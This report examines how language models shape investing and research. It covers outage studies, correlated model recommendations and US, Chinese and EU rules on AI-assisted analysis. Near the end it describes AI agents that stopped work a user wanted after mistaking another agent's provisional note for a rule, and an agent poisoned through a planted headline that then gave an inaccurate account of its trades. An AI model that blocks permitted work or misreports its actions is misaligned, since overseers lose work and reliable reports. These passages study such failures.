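The best-documented case of investors with similar models losing money together happened in August 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT. The investors were quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by formula. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought the shares their models rated highly and bet against an equal value of other shares, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them.

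### August 2007

On 7 and 8 August these funds lost heavily, while share indexes, bonds and other kinds of hedge fund barely moved. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds held, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, a total of 6.85%. Its typical daily move in 2006 had been about 0.5%. On 10 August it gained 5.92%.

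Borrowing made the losses much larger. Suppose a fund had $100 of its investors' money and held $400 of shares and $400 of bets against other shares, a ratio that some firms could use. If it followed the test strategy, it would have had about $73 left by the evening of 9 August. The next day's rebound would have brought it back to about $96 if it had kept its positions, but only to about $84 if it had halved them that evening to limit the damage. Many of the real funds cut their positions during the week and missed part of the rebound.

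Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and buying back shares to close their bets raised the prices of those that similar funds were betting against. Those funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The rebound supports this account, because there would have been no reason for prices to return so quickly if the models had been wrong about the companies.

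In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to work out when the selling happened. Their simulations suggest a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. The simulations also suggest that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew starting on 8 August, so there were fewer buyers when the funds most needed them. Khandani and Lo stress in both papers that their evidence is indirect, because funds don't publish their positions.

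The funds had built their models separately, with no AI company or shared product involved, but they used similar methods and ended up holding many of the same shares. Spreading money over several hundred shares did not protect them, because the other funds had spread theirs in much the same way. The crowding had also grown over time. The same test strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. The strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which Khandani and Lo link partly to competition, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up.

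Forced selling caused the damage in 2007, not a wrong forecast. This fits Kohli's simulations, where the falls came from rules that made many agents sell at once, and shared views alone did not cause them. Analysts don't have to sell anything when their earnings forecasts are wrong, so a shared forecasting error would be unlikely to cause a similar week by itself. It could if many funds had borrowed money to trade on those forecasts.

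### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Nobody outside the AI companies can see which investors consult a model before they trade, but researchers can get around this by studying outages. When ChatGPT fails without warning, all its users lose access at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Researchers can then compare trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day on earlier days.

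Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that fell at least partly within US trading hours and lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. The study compares each share in each five minutes of an outage with the same share in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. The sample covers 2,340 shares that private investors trade often. Brokers usually fill private investors' orders away from the exchanges at a fraction of a cent better than the public price, which lets researchers identify many of their trades.

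| Measure | ChatGPT available | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors' trading volume | baseline | 5.6% lower |
| Price movement explained by the largest pattern common to an industry | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Price movement explained by the largest pattern common to the market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | baseline | 12.1% lower |
| Volatility common to an industry | baseline | 20.6% lower |
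| Volatility common to the market | baseline | 27.5% lower |

Share prices moved together less while ChatGPT was down, and their shared volatility fell more than company-specific volatility. If ChatGPT only made people trade more, that would not obviously explain this difference. Three measures of disagreement among investors also rose. The paper by He concludes that ChatGPT gives many investors similar views, so their mistakes no longer cancel out.

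Private investors' selling is some evidence that these were mistakes. When they sold heavily while ChatGPT was available, prices dipped over the next 15 minutes and recovered within three to five days, which suggests that the selling had pushed prices too low. The recovery was weaker after selling during outages. There was no such reversal after private investors bought.

The evidence on opinions is weaker than it sounds because its three measures come from trading volume, not from asking investors what they thought. They rely on the theory that people who disagree trade more with each other. A more direct test is whether private investors were more often on the same side of the market when ChatGPT was working. During outages, the size of the gap between their buying and selling did not change significantly, but its variability rose significantly.

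The drop in market-wide volatility also looks too large. It's hard to see how a 5.6% fall in private investors' trading could remove more than a quarter of the movement that all shares have in common. The sample has 1.6 million observations but only 21 outages from which to measure market-wide effects, so a few turbulent days among the controls could have changed the result a lot.

### The opposite reading

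An earlier study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*, also used outages and found some of the same effects. During them, trading volume fell, especially for companies with fresh news and those whose institutional shareholders trade often. Share prices varied less, and each trade moved the price less.

The two studies interpret the last result in opposite ways. Dealers raise the price after a purchase if they suspect the buyer knows something, so trades move prices more when well-informed people are trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao conclude that outages keep informed traders out of the market, and report that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run. The other study, by He, attributes the result to private investors who, without ChatGPT, go back to their habit of buying after falls and selling after rises, which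 makes it easier for others to trade.

Each could be right about different investors. A fund that uses ChatGPT to get through a long filing before its competitors may make prices more accurate, while thousands of private investors who ask it the same question about the same share may not. The market-wide data don't separate the two groups.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two effects in one model. As more investors use language models, their trades contain more information, but their errors also become more alike, so market efficiency should rise and then fall. Prices absorbed news more slowly during outages, and companies more exposed to ChatGPT gained more efficiency after its launch. Those gains peaked around October 2023, about ten and a half months after the launch. The theory predicts a peak, but it could have other causes, such as competing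 models that drew users away from ChatGPT.

### What an outage misses

An outage removes ChatGPT for only a few hours, so it can't show the effect of months of use. Someone who asked about a company on Monday still has the answer when the service fails on Tuesday. Some investors can also switch to another model during the outage, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Trading may also fall for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's answers, since people who lose a tool in the middle of a task may stop trading out of annoyance.

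Outages might also be more likely on days of heavy use, which could be busy days in the market too. OpenAI's incident reports let He identify the cause of 11 of the 21 outages. These causes included software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a data centre, none of which has a plausible link to share prices. The causes of the other ten are unknown, but the fall in trading volume remained when days with major economic announcements were excluded.

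A study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic deals with whether investors switch to another AI provider when one fails. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), the study covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates failures at one provider from failures at several. If investors normally switch, failures at several providers should have the larger effect. But the study measures how share prices react to news, so it doesn't directly test whether investors trade alike.

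### Trading since ChatGPT's launch

Other researchers compare trading before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which can show lasting changes that an outage can't. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study by J. Wang (2026) which found that trading in companies that are hard to understand became more one-sided after the release, meaning that buyers or sellers outnumbered the other side by more than before. Investors who rely on the same models would produce this pattern, because when they share a misreading of a complicated company, they trade in the same direction.

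A separate study by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh points the same way. They measured how much a language model could help an ordinary reader understand each company's filings. According to UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, private investors' trading became more aligned after the launch in companies where the model could help most, particularly after good news. Trading costs also fell in those companies and their share prices became more stable. He's outage results imply that ChatGPT raises trading costs, so the two studies disagree on whether the change was good for the market. (The university's article carries a note that AI wrote it and a member of staff edited it.)

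Comparisons with 2022 are also hard to interpret because other things changed in the same years, such as a sharp rise in interest rates and the growing dominance of a small group of technology companies. Comparing companies that AI explains well with those it explains poorly controls for general changes like these, but not for changes that affected complicated companies in particular.

Investors can trade more alike without sharing an error. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research, co-authored by Xiumin Martin, which found that private investors' trading around earnings calls has come to look more like that of large institutions. If the institutions are better informed, private investors may be making fewer mistakes, even though more of them now trade alike.

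Online discussions suggest that the effects of AI-written posts on investors depend on where they appear. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, ran posts about US companies through software that detects AI-written text. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article and authors are paid, readers' comments agreed more with one another after articles that were probably written with AI. The views in those articles also predicted share returns over the next week. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no review before publication, readers did not agree more after AI-written posts. The mood of the posts spread to the comments, and sharp price jumps became more common over the following days.

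Posters on WallStreetBets used AI more after heavy buying by private investors, so that buying, rather than the posts, may have caused some of those jumps. Still, agreement on Seeking Alpha came with better information. The outage studies can't test for this because their data don't include what ChatGPT told anyone.

### Three models that almost always agree

Zhang recorded what the models themselves recommended. Between 17 February and 24 November 2026, a system that Zhang built asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek every day for a call on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology. Zhang counted Buys and Sells and left out Holds:

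| Model | Buys and Sells | Sells, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 27.5% |

In 100 cases, all three made a call on the same company on the same day in a calm market, and the later share price was known. A market counted as calm if the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over the previous month or so. All three said Buy in 97 of these cases. After a fall in the index, all three said Buy 95.6% of the time.

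Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors. By the same calculation as in the simulations, this gives an effective number of 1.03, so the three models were equivalent to about one independent model. A majority vote of the three was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for a single model. A majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

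The figure of 1.03 adds little to the 97%. Models that all say Buy are either all right or all wrong, so their errors must be almost perfectly correlated. Three excellent analysts who separately reached the same correct view would get the same score. The figure also can't be compared with the roughly two independent investors in the simulations, because Ross and colleagues first removed the part of each trade that the share's value justified.

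The models agreed less than the 97% figure suggests, because it covers only the occasions when all three gave a Buy or Sell. That happened 189 times in the whole period. Gemini alone gave a Buy or Sell 685 times, so on most of those days at least one other model must have given a Hold or no answer. DeepSeek gave a Sell 205 times, but almost never on a day when both of the others gave a Buy or Sell. A count that included Holds would show far more disagreement.

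A strong lean towards buying remains, especially in Claude, which recommended Sell 20 times in nine months. Human analysts also issue few Sells, so the lean may come partly from the models' training data. It loses investors money when the market falls. Between 7 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% and NVIDIA fell 47.1%. The share of DeepSeek's ratings that were Buys dropped in the last months, but Claude's stayed high. Zhang calculated that an investor who bought $500,000 of shares on every Claude Buy and never sold would have lost $63.9 million of $544.2 million by the end. Allowing at most five such purchases per company would have cut the loss to $0.4 million of $54.5 million.

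This evidence comes from one person's system, a short list of companies and one sell-off. Zhang chose the companies and added to the list during the year. Most were technology companies, and enthusiasm about AI was high that year, so any set of advisers might have agreed.

### Six models that disagree

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Machines Disagree*. They gave models from six providers the same news headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024. Each model judged whether the news was good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month, or answered "unknown", and gave a score from 0 to 100 for each period.

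Six models rated a headline reporting that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture. Asked about the next day, four rated the news good, and OpenAI's and Google's rated it bad. Asked about the next month, OpenAI's and Google's rated it good, Mistral's rated it bad, and the other three answered "unknown". Across all the headlines, the typical spread between providers was 12% to 39% of the average answer, depending on the measure.

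Disagreement among the models seems to matter in the market. Shares on which they disagreed more had lower returns over the rest of the week and more trading the next day. Cheng and colleagues also found that the models disagreed partly because they picked out different causes and effects in the same headline, so they think the disagreement isn't just noise.

Some of the disagreement between models is probably noise. In slides presented by Cheng (2026), two of the six models, OpenAI's and the one behind Microsoft's Copilot, are both GPT-4o mini, running on different companies' computers. In the AMC example, these two gave opposite answers for the next day, although the researchers had set the randomness to its minimum. The six providers therefore supplied only five different models, and a user who compared ChatGPT with Copilot might have mistaken a chance difference for a second opinion.

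The two studies measured different things, which explains much of the gap. Zhang's count leaves out neutral answers, while Cheng and colleagues' scores include even small differences. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024, such as Claude 3 Haiku and an early Llama 3. If more capable models behave more alike, as Ross and colleagues concluded, 2026 models should disagree less. Testing this would require giving the same headlines to old and new models, which neither study did.

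Neither study compared the models with people. The spread among human readers of the same headline might be much larger than 12%. If so, a market full of these models would be more uniform than one without them, even though the models disagree. That would fit the outage results. Models from different providers add variety only if investors use them. He cites an estimate that ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to the leading AI tools in April 2025, so most investors who ask an AI are probably using the same provider.

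### What supervisors are doing

Official warnings came before most of this evidence. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among AI's main risks to the financial system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had raised similar concerns a month earlier, and the Bank of England did so in April 2025. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, named concentration among AI suppliers as a risk in March 2025.

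Supervisors mostly collect data about suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms were already using AI. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named. In October 2025 the FSB reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, and that differing definitions made their figures hard to compare.

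Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to consider whether they depend too much on one of them. Britain's regulators gained powers the same month over outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Both sets of rules mainly address the danger that a supplier stops working, and neither limits how many firms may base their decisions on the same model.

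A limit would be hard to design, because the harm arises only when many firms choose the same model. The IMF advised exchanges and regulators to consider new trading halts for sudden price swings and to review margin requirements, the deposits investors must keep against borrowed positions. These measures are closer to the remedies that worked in Kohli's simulations, and they can slow forced selling whatever its cause.

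Counting suppliers would have given no warning in 2007, when the funds had built their own models. It would also make ChatGPT and Copilot look like two sources of advice even where they ran the same model. Supervisors could measure similarity directly by putting the same questions to the models firms use and comparing the answers, much as Zhang did with three public models. They would then need firms' positions to see whether similar answers had led to similar trades.

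## Who answers for AI-assisted analysis

Under US law, analysts must believe what they publish, and firms must supervise them. Both duties are older than language models, and regulators have mostly applied them to AI unchanged. No US regulator punishes an analyst merely because an honest forecast turned out wrong.

### The analyst's certificate

The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (Regulation AC) requires analysts to certify, in every research report from a US broker, that "all of the views expressed" accurately reflect their personal views of the companies and their shares. Deloitte's *Regulation AC* reproduces the wording. The SEC adopted the rule in 2003, after cases over research that had flattered banks' clients.

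The rule defines a research analyst as a natural person, so a model can't sign. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Relating to Analyst Certification*, junior analysts who worked on a report but were not primarily responsible for its content don't have to certify it. A firm can't avoid the requirement by taking the analysts' names off the report. Senior analysts therefore already sign reports that other people helped write, and a model's draft fits the rule in much the same way.

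An analyst can truthfully certify an AI-drafted report if they have read it and agree with it. Suppose a model drafts a report on a retailer, with a Buy recommendation and an EPS forecast of $2.10. An analyst who privately expects $1.90 can't certify it, and neither can one who never read the draft and so has no view.

Many real cases probably fall in between. In the forecasting experiments, people moved their own estimates a long way towards an AI's number, and they presumably believed their revised forecasts. An analyst who moves from $1.90 to $2.10 after reading the draft may sincerely hold the new view, and the certificate would not show that it came from a model.

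Facts are a weaker spot, because a sales figure that the model invented isn't a view. On a plain reading of the rules, the duties would apply roughly like this:

| What went wrong with an AI-drafted report | Analyst's certificate | Firm's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst disagreed with the recommendation but published it | False | Breached if reasonable supervision would have caught it |
| The analyst signed without reading the draft | Probably false | Probably breached |
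| The analyst agreed with the draft, but the model had invented a figure | Probably true | Probably breached if nobody checked the figure |
| The analyst agreed and the figures were right, but the forecast missed | True | Met |

The SEC has rarely enforced Regulation AC. Compliance Week described 13 quiet years before the SEC charged an analyst named Grom, who settled without admitting or denying the findings. Such cases are hard to prove because the SEC needs evidence of what the analyst privately thought. AI tools might make that evidence easier to get. For example, an analyst would have trouble explaining a log that showed them approving a 30-page draft two minutes after opening it.

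### The firm's duty to supervise

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and Rule 2210 sets standards for what it tells the public. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), also called Notice 24-09, reminds firms that these rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, and creates no new requirements. The standards for public communications are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and firms should evaluate a tool before they use it.

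The rules also cover tools from outside suppliers, including AI features built into products a firm already uses. FactSet, for example, gave existing subscribers its Mercury feature at no extra cost. A broker whose analysts used Mercury had to supervise that use, even if nobody at the firm had decided to buy an AI tool.

It is less clear how much checking is enough. The notice's most detailed passage mentions model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the reliability and accuracy of the model, but it concerns firms that use AI for supervision, such as reviewing employees' emails. FINRA gave no similar list for research. A firm that traces every figure in an AI-drafted report to its source and a firm that traces only a sample could both argue that their systems are reasonable. FINRA invited firms to ask how a rule applies to a particular use and said it might issue more guidance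 or propose changes.

### Advisers and their clients

Unlike a sell-side analyst, who writes for anyone who receives the report, an investment adviser works for particular clients. The adviser owes them a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which means acting in their interest with care and loyalty. The SEC explained in 2019 that care includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who passes on an AI's recommendation without checking the facts behind it would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the model is usually accurate.

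The duty of loyalty becomes an issue when the tool favours products that pay the adviser more. An adviser can't simply contract out of these duties, as one of the firms in the SEC's first AI cases found.

### What the SEC has punished

On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the company had no such capability.

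Delphia admitted to SEC staff that it had not used any client data and had not built an algorithm to do so, according to JD Supra's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC’s Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable*. It corrected some of its statements but kept implying in emails to investors, social media posts and press releases that it had such AI. It agreed to pay a penalty of $225,000, about 3% of the money it managed, which SEC Actions' *This Week In Securities Litigation* (2024) puts at about $7 million.

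Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false and misleading. According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), the firm also advertised more than $6 billion in assets on its platform while reporting none, and forecasts 34% better than the IMF's. The 34% figure means little without the error measure, the period and the countries compared. The SEC also found that a clause in the firm's client contract impermissibly limited its liability. The firm agreed to pay $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

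These cases were fairly simple. The SEC's Marketing Rule forbids registered advisers from putting untrue statements of material fact in their advertisements, so the SEC did not have to judge whether an AI's advice was good.

Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports a later case of plainer fraud, in which the SEC has sued two shell entities over a fake crypto trading platform. The entities promised AI trading signals that never existed. The SEC alleges that they impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities, drew in more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups, and took $12.5 million.

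The SEC's current priorities are similar. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* says the SEC is targeting people who use AI to deceive social media users and companies that don't properly disclose their own use of it. The SEC also created a post for AI and examinations in July. Nicodemus's *By creating a new AI and exams position* (2026) interprets this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement of the Marketing Rule.

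None of this concerns a working model that gave an analyst a wrong number. An analyst who signed a report full of invented figures could well be charged personally, since two thirds of the 235 standalone actions the SEC filed in its last financial year named at least one individual (SEC, 2026). But the cases so far give little idea of how much checking would count as a defence.

Private lawsuits may settle who answers for AI-assisted analysis before regulators do. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, because ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022. The article also warns that standard insurance policies have large gaps, so a firm might have to pay for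 an AI mistake itself.

### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have applied to brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. An example would be a trading app that learns which notifications make each customer trade more.

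Firms often disclose conflicts of interest, but the proposal would have required them to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. The experiment with the two index funds supports that approach, because the chatbot that promoted the worse fund was just as persuasive when people knew the bank had a financial interest. Critics objected that the proposal's definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet.

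The SEC withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, on 12 June 2025. Any future rule would have to start with a new proposal, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The older duties, examinations and cases over false claims remain. Some staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal also address companies' AI disclosures, but EconoTimes notes that neither is a Commission rule.

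### China's ban on unchecked AI output

In 2026 the Securities Association of China, an industry body, included a new norm on AI in its statistical report on brokers' research business. It told firms to set up internal controls for reviewing AI content, and forbade analysts to adopt AI-generated data, views, projections or conclusions without verifying them. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (李, 2026), a column in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, describes the errors behind the norm. Some analysts had copied AI-generated figures and opinions into reports unchecked, and some had signed reports containing policy information and industry statistics that the AI had made up. As a result, reports misdated government policies and used data that nobody could trace. The column names no broker and gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common these errors were.

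Chinese rules already required specialist analysts to review each report before publication, but they had no procedure for AI. Under the new norm, an analyst who publishes an invented figure breaks the rules even if he or she sincerely holds the view built on it, a case that Regulation AC handles badly. Read literally, the norm also prohibits publishing an unchecked figure that happens to be right.

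李 argues that false material often reaches readers because firms lose track of their sources well before review, when staff mix public information, interview notes, bought data and AI text in one document. By the time a reviewer reads the report, a made-up number looks like any other. The association therefore also asked firms to control the sources of their research from start to finish.

Checking takes time, and Chinese brokers have a reason to publish more with fewer people because their commissions have shrunk since a reform of fund fees. In the FactSet study, busy analysts became relatively less accurate, which suggests that this is a bad time to rely on careful reading.

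### The EU and Britain

European rules address facts more directly than Regulation AC does. A 2016 EU regulation requires anyone who produces an investment recommendation to name the people involved, separate facts from estimates and opinions, and use reliable sources or say clearly where a source's reliability is in doubt. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. An analyst who published an AI's invented statistic as fact would have trouble complying with them.

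EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from someone else, and has extended its expectations about governance and explainability to AI.

British regulators have relied mainly on existing rules rather than writing special ones for AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each main area of a firm has a named manager who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. An executive could therefore be held responsible if the research department published invented figures in a report they never saw. The Bank of England's model risk principles for banks, in force since May 2024, define a model broadly enough to include systems whose output isn't a number.

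### How banks check their models

Model risk management is a firm's procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and documenting its models. From April 2011, the main US standard was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

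Suppose a bank builds a boosted-tree model like Ham's to forecast earnings. Its developers would start by stating what the model is for, then test it on companies and years left out of the training data. Before anyone used it, validators would examine the design, the assumptions and the data. Under the guidance, the people who do this "effective challenge" should have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

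A good validator would ask whether the training data contained any results that companies had not yet announced. Other researchers raised this kind of question about van Binsbergen and colleagues' paper only after publication, and the look-ahead bias they found undid its trading profits.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with actual earnings, a step called outcomes analysis, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if the errors pass a set limit. It also monitors market changes that might make the model less reliable. Ham's best model lost some of its lead around the ends of recessions, so a bank might decide in advance to give it less weight then. The bank also documents its models and keeps an inventory of them, so that someone else can take over and see what earlier reviewers found.

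The amount of review should depend on what is at stake. A model that guides decisions about a large portfolio needs a thorough review, while an immaterial one may only need to be listed in the inventory and checked occasionally.

Suppliers' models are harder to check, because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect a bank to understand how the product works, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and track its results. A bank that can't look inside a supplier's model can still score a few thousand of its earnings forecasts within a year.

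SR 26-2 is less strict than its predecessor, SR 11-7, in some respects. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or broken laws. Under SR 11-7, people independent of the developers validated models. SR 26-2 gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to how the department doing it is organised.

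It also asks banks to consider the combined risk when several of their own models share data, assumptions or methods, but it leaves similar models at different banks to the authorities that oversee the whole financial system.

### Language models fall outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the footnote, banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls these tools need.

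Oddly, the guidance applies when a bank's boosted-tree model forecasts EPS of $2.08, but not when an analyst gets the same figure from a language model. Yet the language model may give a different number when asked again, may have memorized part of its back-test, and its stated confidence may stay the same after its accuracy drops. Banks can choose to hold it to the same standard. According to the OCC, the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

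Ren and colleagues give a practical reason for treating language models separately. The older rules assume that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, that the system keeps no memory apart from the firm's own books, and that a validated model behaves the same way until the firm changes it. An AI agent can break all three assumptions. It produces an explanation that may not match how it reached the decision, stores beliefs that affect later decisions, and may run on a model that the supplier has updated since the bank tested it.

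Model updates also cause problems for an analyst who uses a chatbot. A bank that spent six months scoring a model's earnings forecasts would have to start again after an update, or assume that the new version is at least as good.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and according to a note in it, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

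The framework ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do, the authority the bank gives them and how closely people supervise them, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. AI-assisted research is hard to rank this way because the draft is internal but the finished report goes to clients who may trade on it.

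Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A research report would normally have a human in the loop, but a system that updates forecasts for 3,000 companies every night could realistically have only a human on the loop.

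The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. It tells banks what examiners may ask, such as what a tool is for, what it must not do, who is responsible for it and when a person must review its work.

By June 2026, US examiners had also begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September. In October, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described US and European regulators looking at AI agents, cyber defences and banks' ability to recover from disruption. Regulators are mostly concerned with security and operations, and an inaccurate earnings forecast matters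 little to a bank examiner unless the bank's own money depends on it.

### What firms say they do

*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already piloting AI agents. Banks readily describe their controls on these agents. Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management said the bank would keep human oversight at all times and give agents no autonomy over portfolio decisions. At UBS, agents can carry out trades and money transfers after an adviser approves them. BNY gives each of its "digital employees" a login and a human manager, who trains it and reviews its work.

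These statements describe procedure, and the banks gave no figures on how often the people in charge catch a mistake. The limit on portfolio decisions is the most credible because a bank can enforce it by withholding access, but it doesn't protect a client from an adviser who accepts a bad recommendation. The value of human approval depends on the person approving, and in the fund experiment people followed the chatbot's bad advice nearly as readily as its good advice.

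A firm could test its reviewers by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. Suppose AI drafts contain a serious error 10% of the time, the firm publishes 1,000 reports a year, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Then 20 flawed reports go out each year. If AI lets the firm publish 2,000 reports with the same reviewers, and the rushed reviewers catch only 60% of the errors, the number rises to 80. In both years the firm could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had approved every report, so the regulator could not detect the increase from that statement alone.

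Another common promise is that each statement can be traced to its source. In Lee and colleagues' tests, checking summaries against the source reduced the number of changed judgments, but many remained. A trace can confirm that a sentence is in the filing, but it can't show whether the summary left out the sentence that follows.

*What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) gives a rare account of such controls in use. The process kept judgment, calculations, and evidence from companies' filings separate, and asked the same questions about every company in the same order. Even so, two sentences that an AI agent wrote as a working thought ended up in the record of the project's rules, with nothing to mark them as provisional. Later agents mistook them for an approved rule, which eventually stopped work that Lozovoy wanted done.

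Most of the failures were just as mundane. Sometimes it was unclear which of two sources should take precedence, whether an agent had done something or only planned to, or whether a piece of work was finished. The account covers about twenty companies over one quarter, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the controls made the research more accurate. But it describes mistakes that checking the numbers alone would have missed.

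### Can a log explain a decision?

Logs are supposed to let people check afterwards what happened. Ren and colleagues reviewed the research on AI trading agents and asked whether someone could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They listed ten things worth recording, including time-stamped inputs, the model's version and memory contents, human approvals, and outside records such as a broker's statement. No study recorded everything a reviewer would need. The review covered only research, and a bank's internal systems may keep better records.

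Their invented example shows why the agent's own account isn't enough. On day 1, someone plants a false headline about an NVIDIA upgrade in an agent's news feed. The agent stores the belief that the outlook is good and buys 3,000 shares in two orders over the next four days. A loss on day 9 leads to a review. Asked why it bought, the agent cites the upgrade and puts its confidence at 90%. Only outside records show that the original news source never carried the headline, and that the broker holds 2,800 shares instead of 3,000.

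An analyst's AI assistant might store a wrong tax rate in March and use it in every earnings forecast until someone notices in November. To correct the errors, the firm would need to know which forecasts had used that rate.

Even good records may not show where a failure began. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of AI agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

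### Who learns to check

Much of the routine checking in finance falls to junior staff. AI threatens their jobs first, because it does well at the tasks they start with, such as summarising documents and building spreadsheets. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new product might threaten the role of junior analysts at investment banks.

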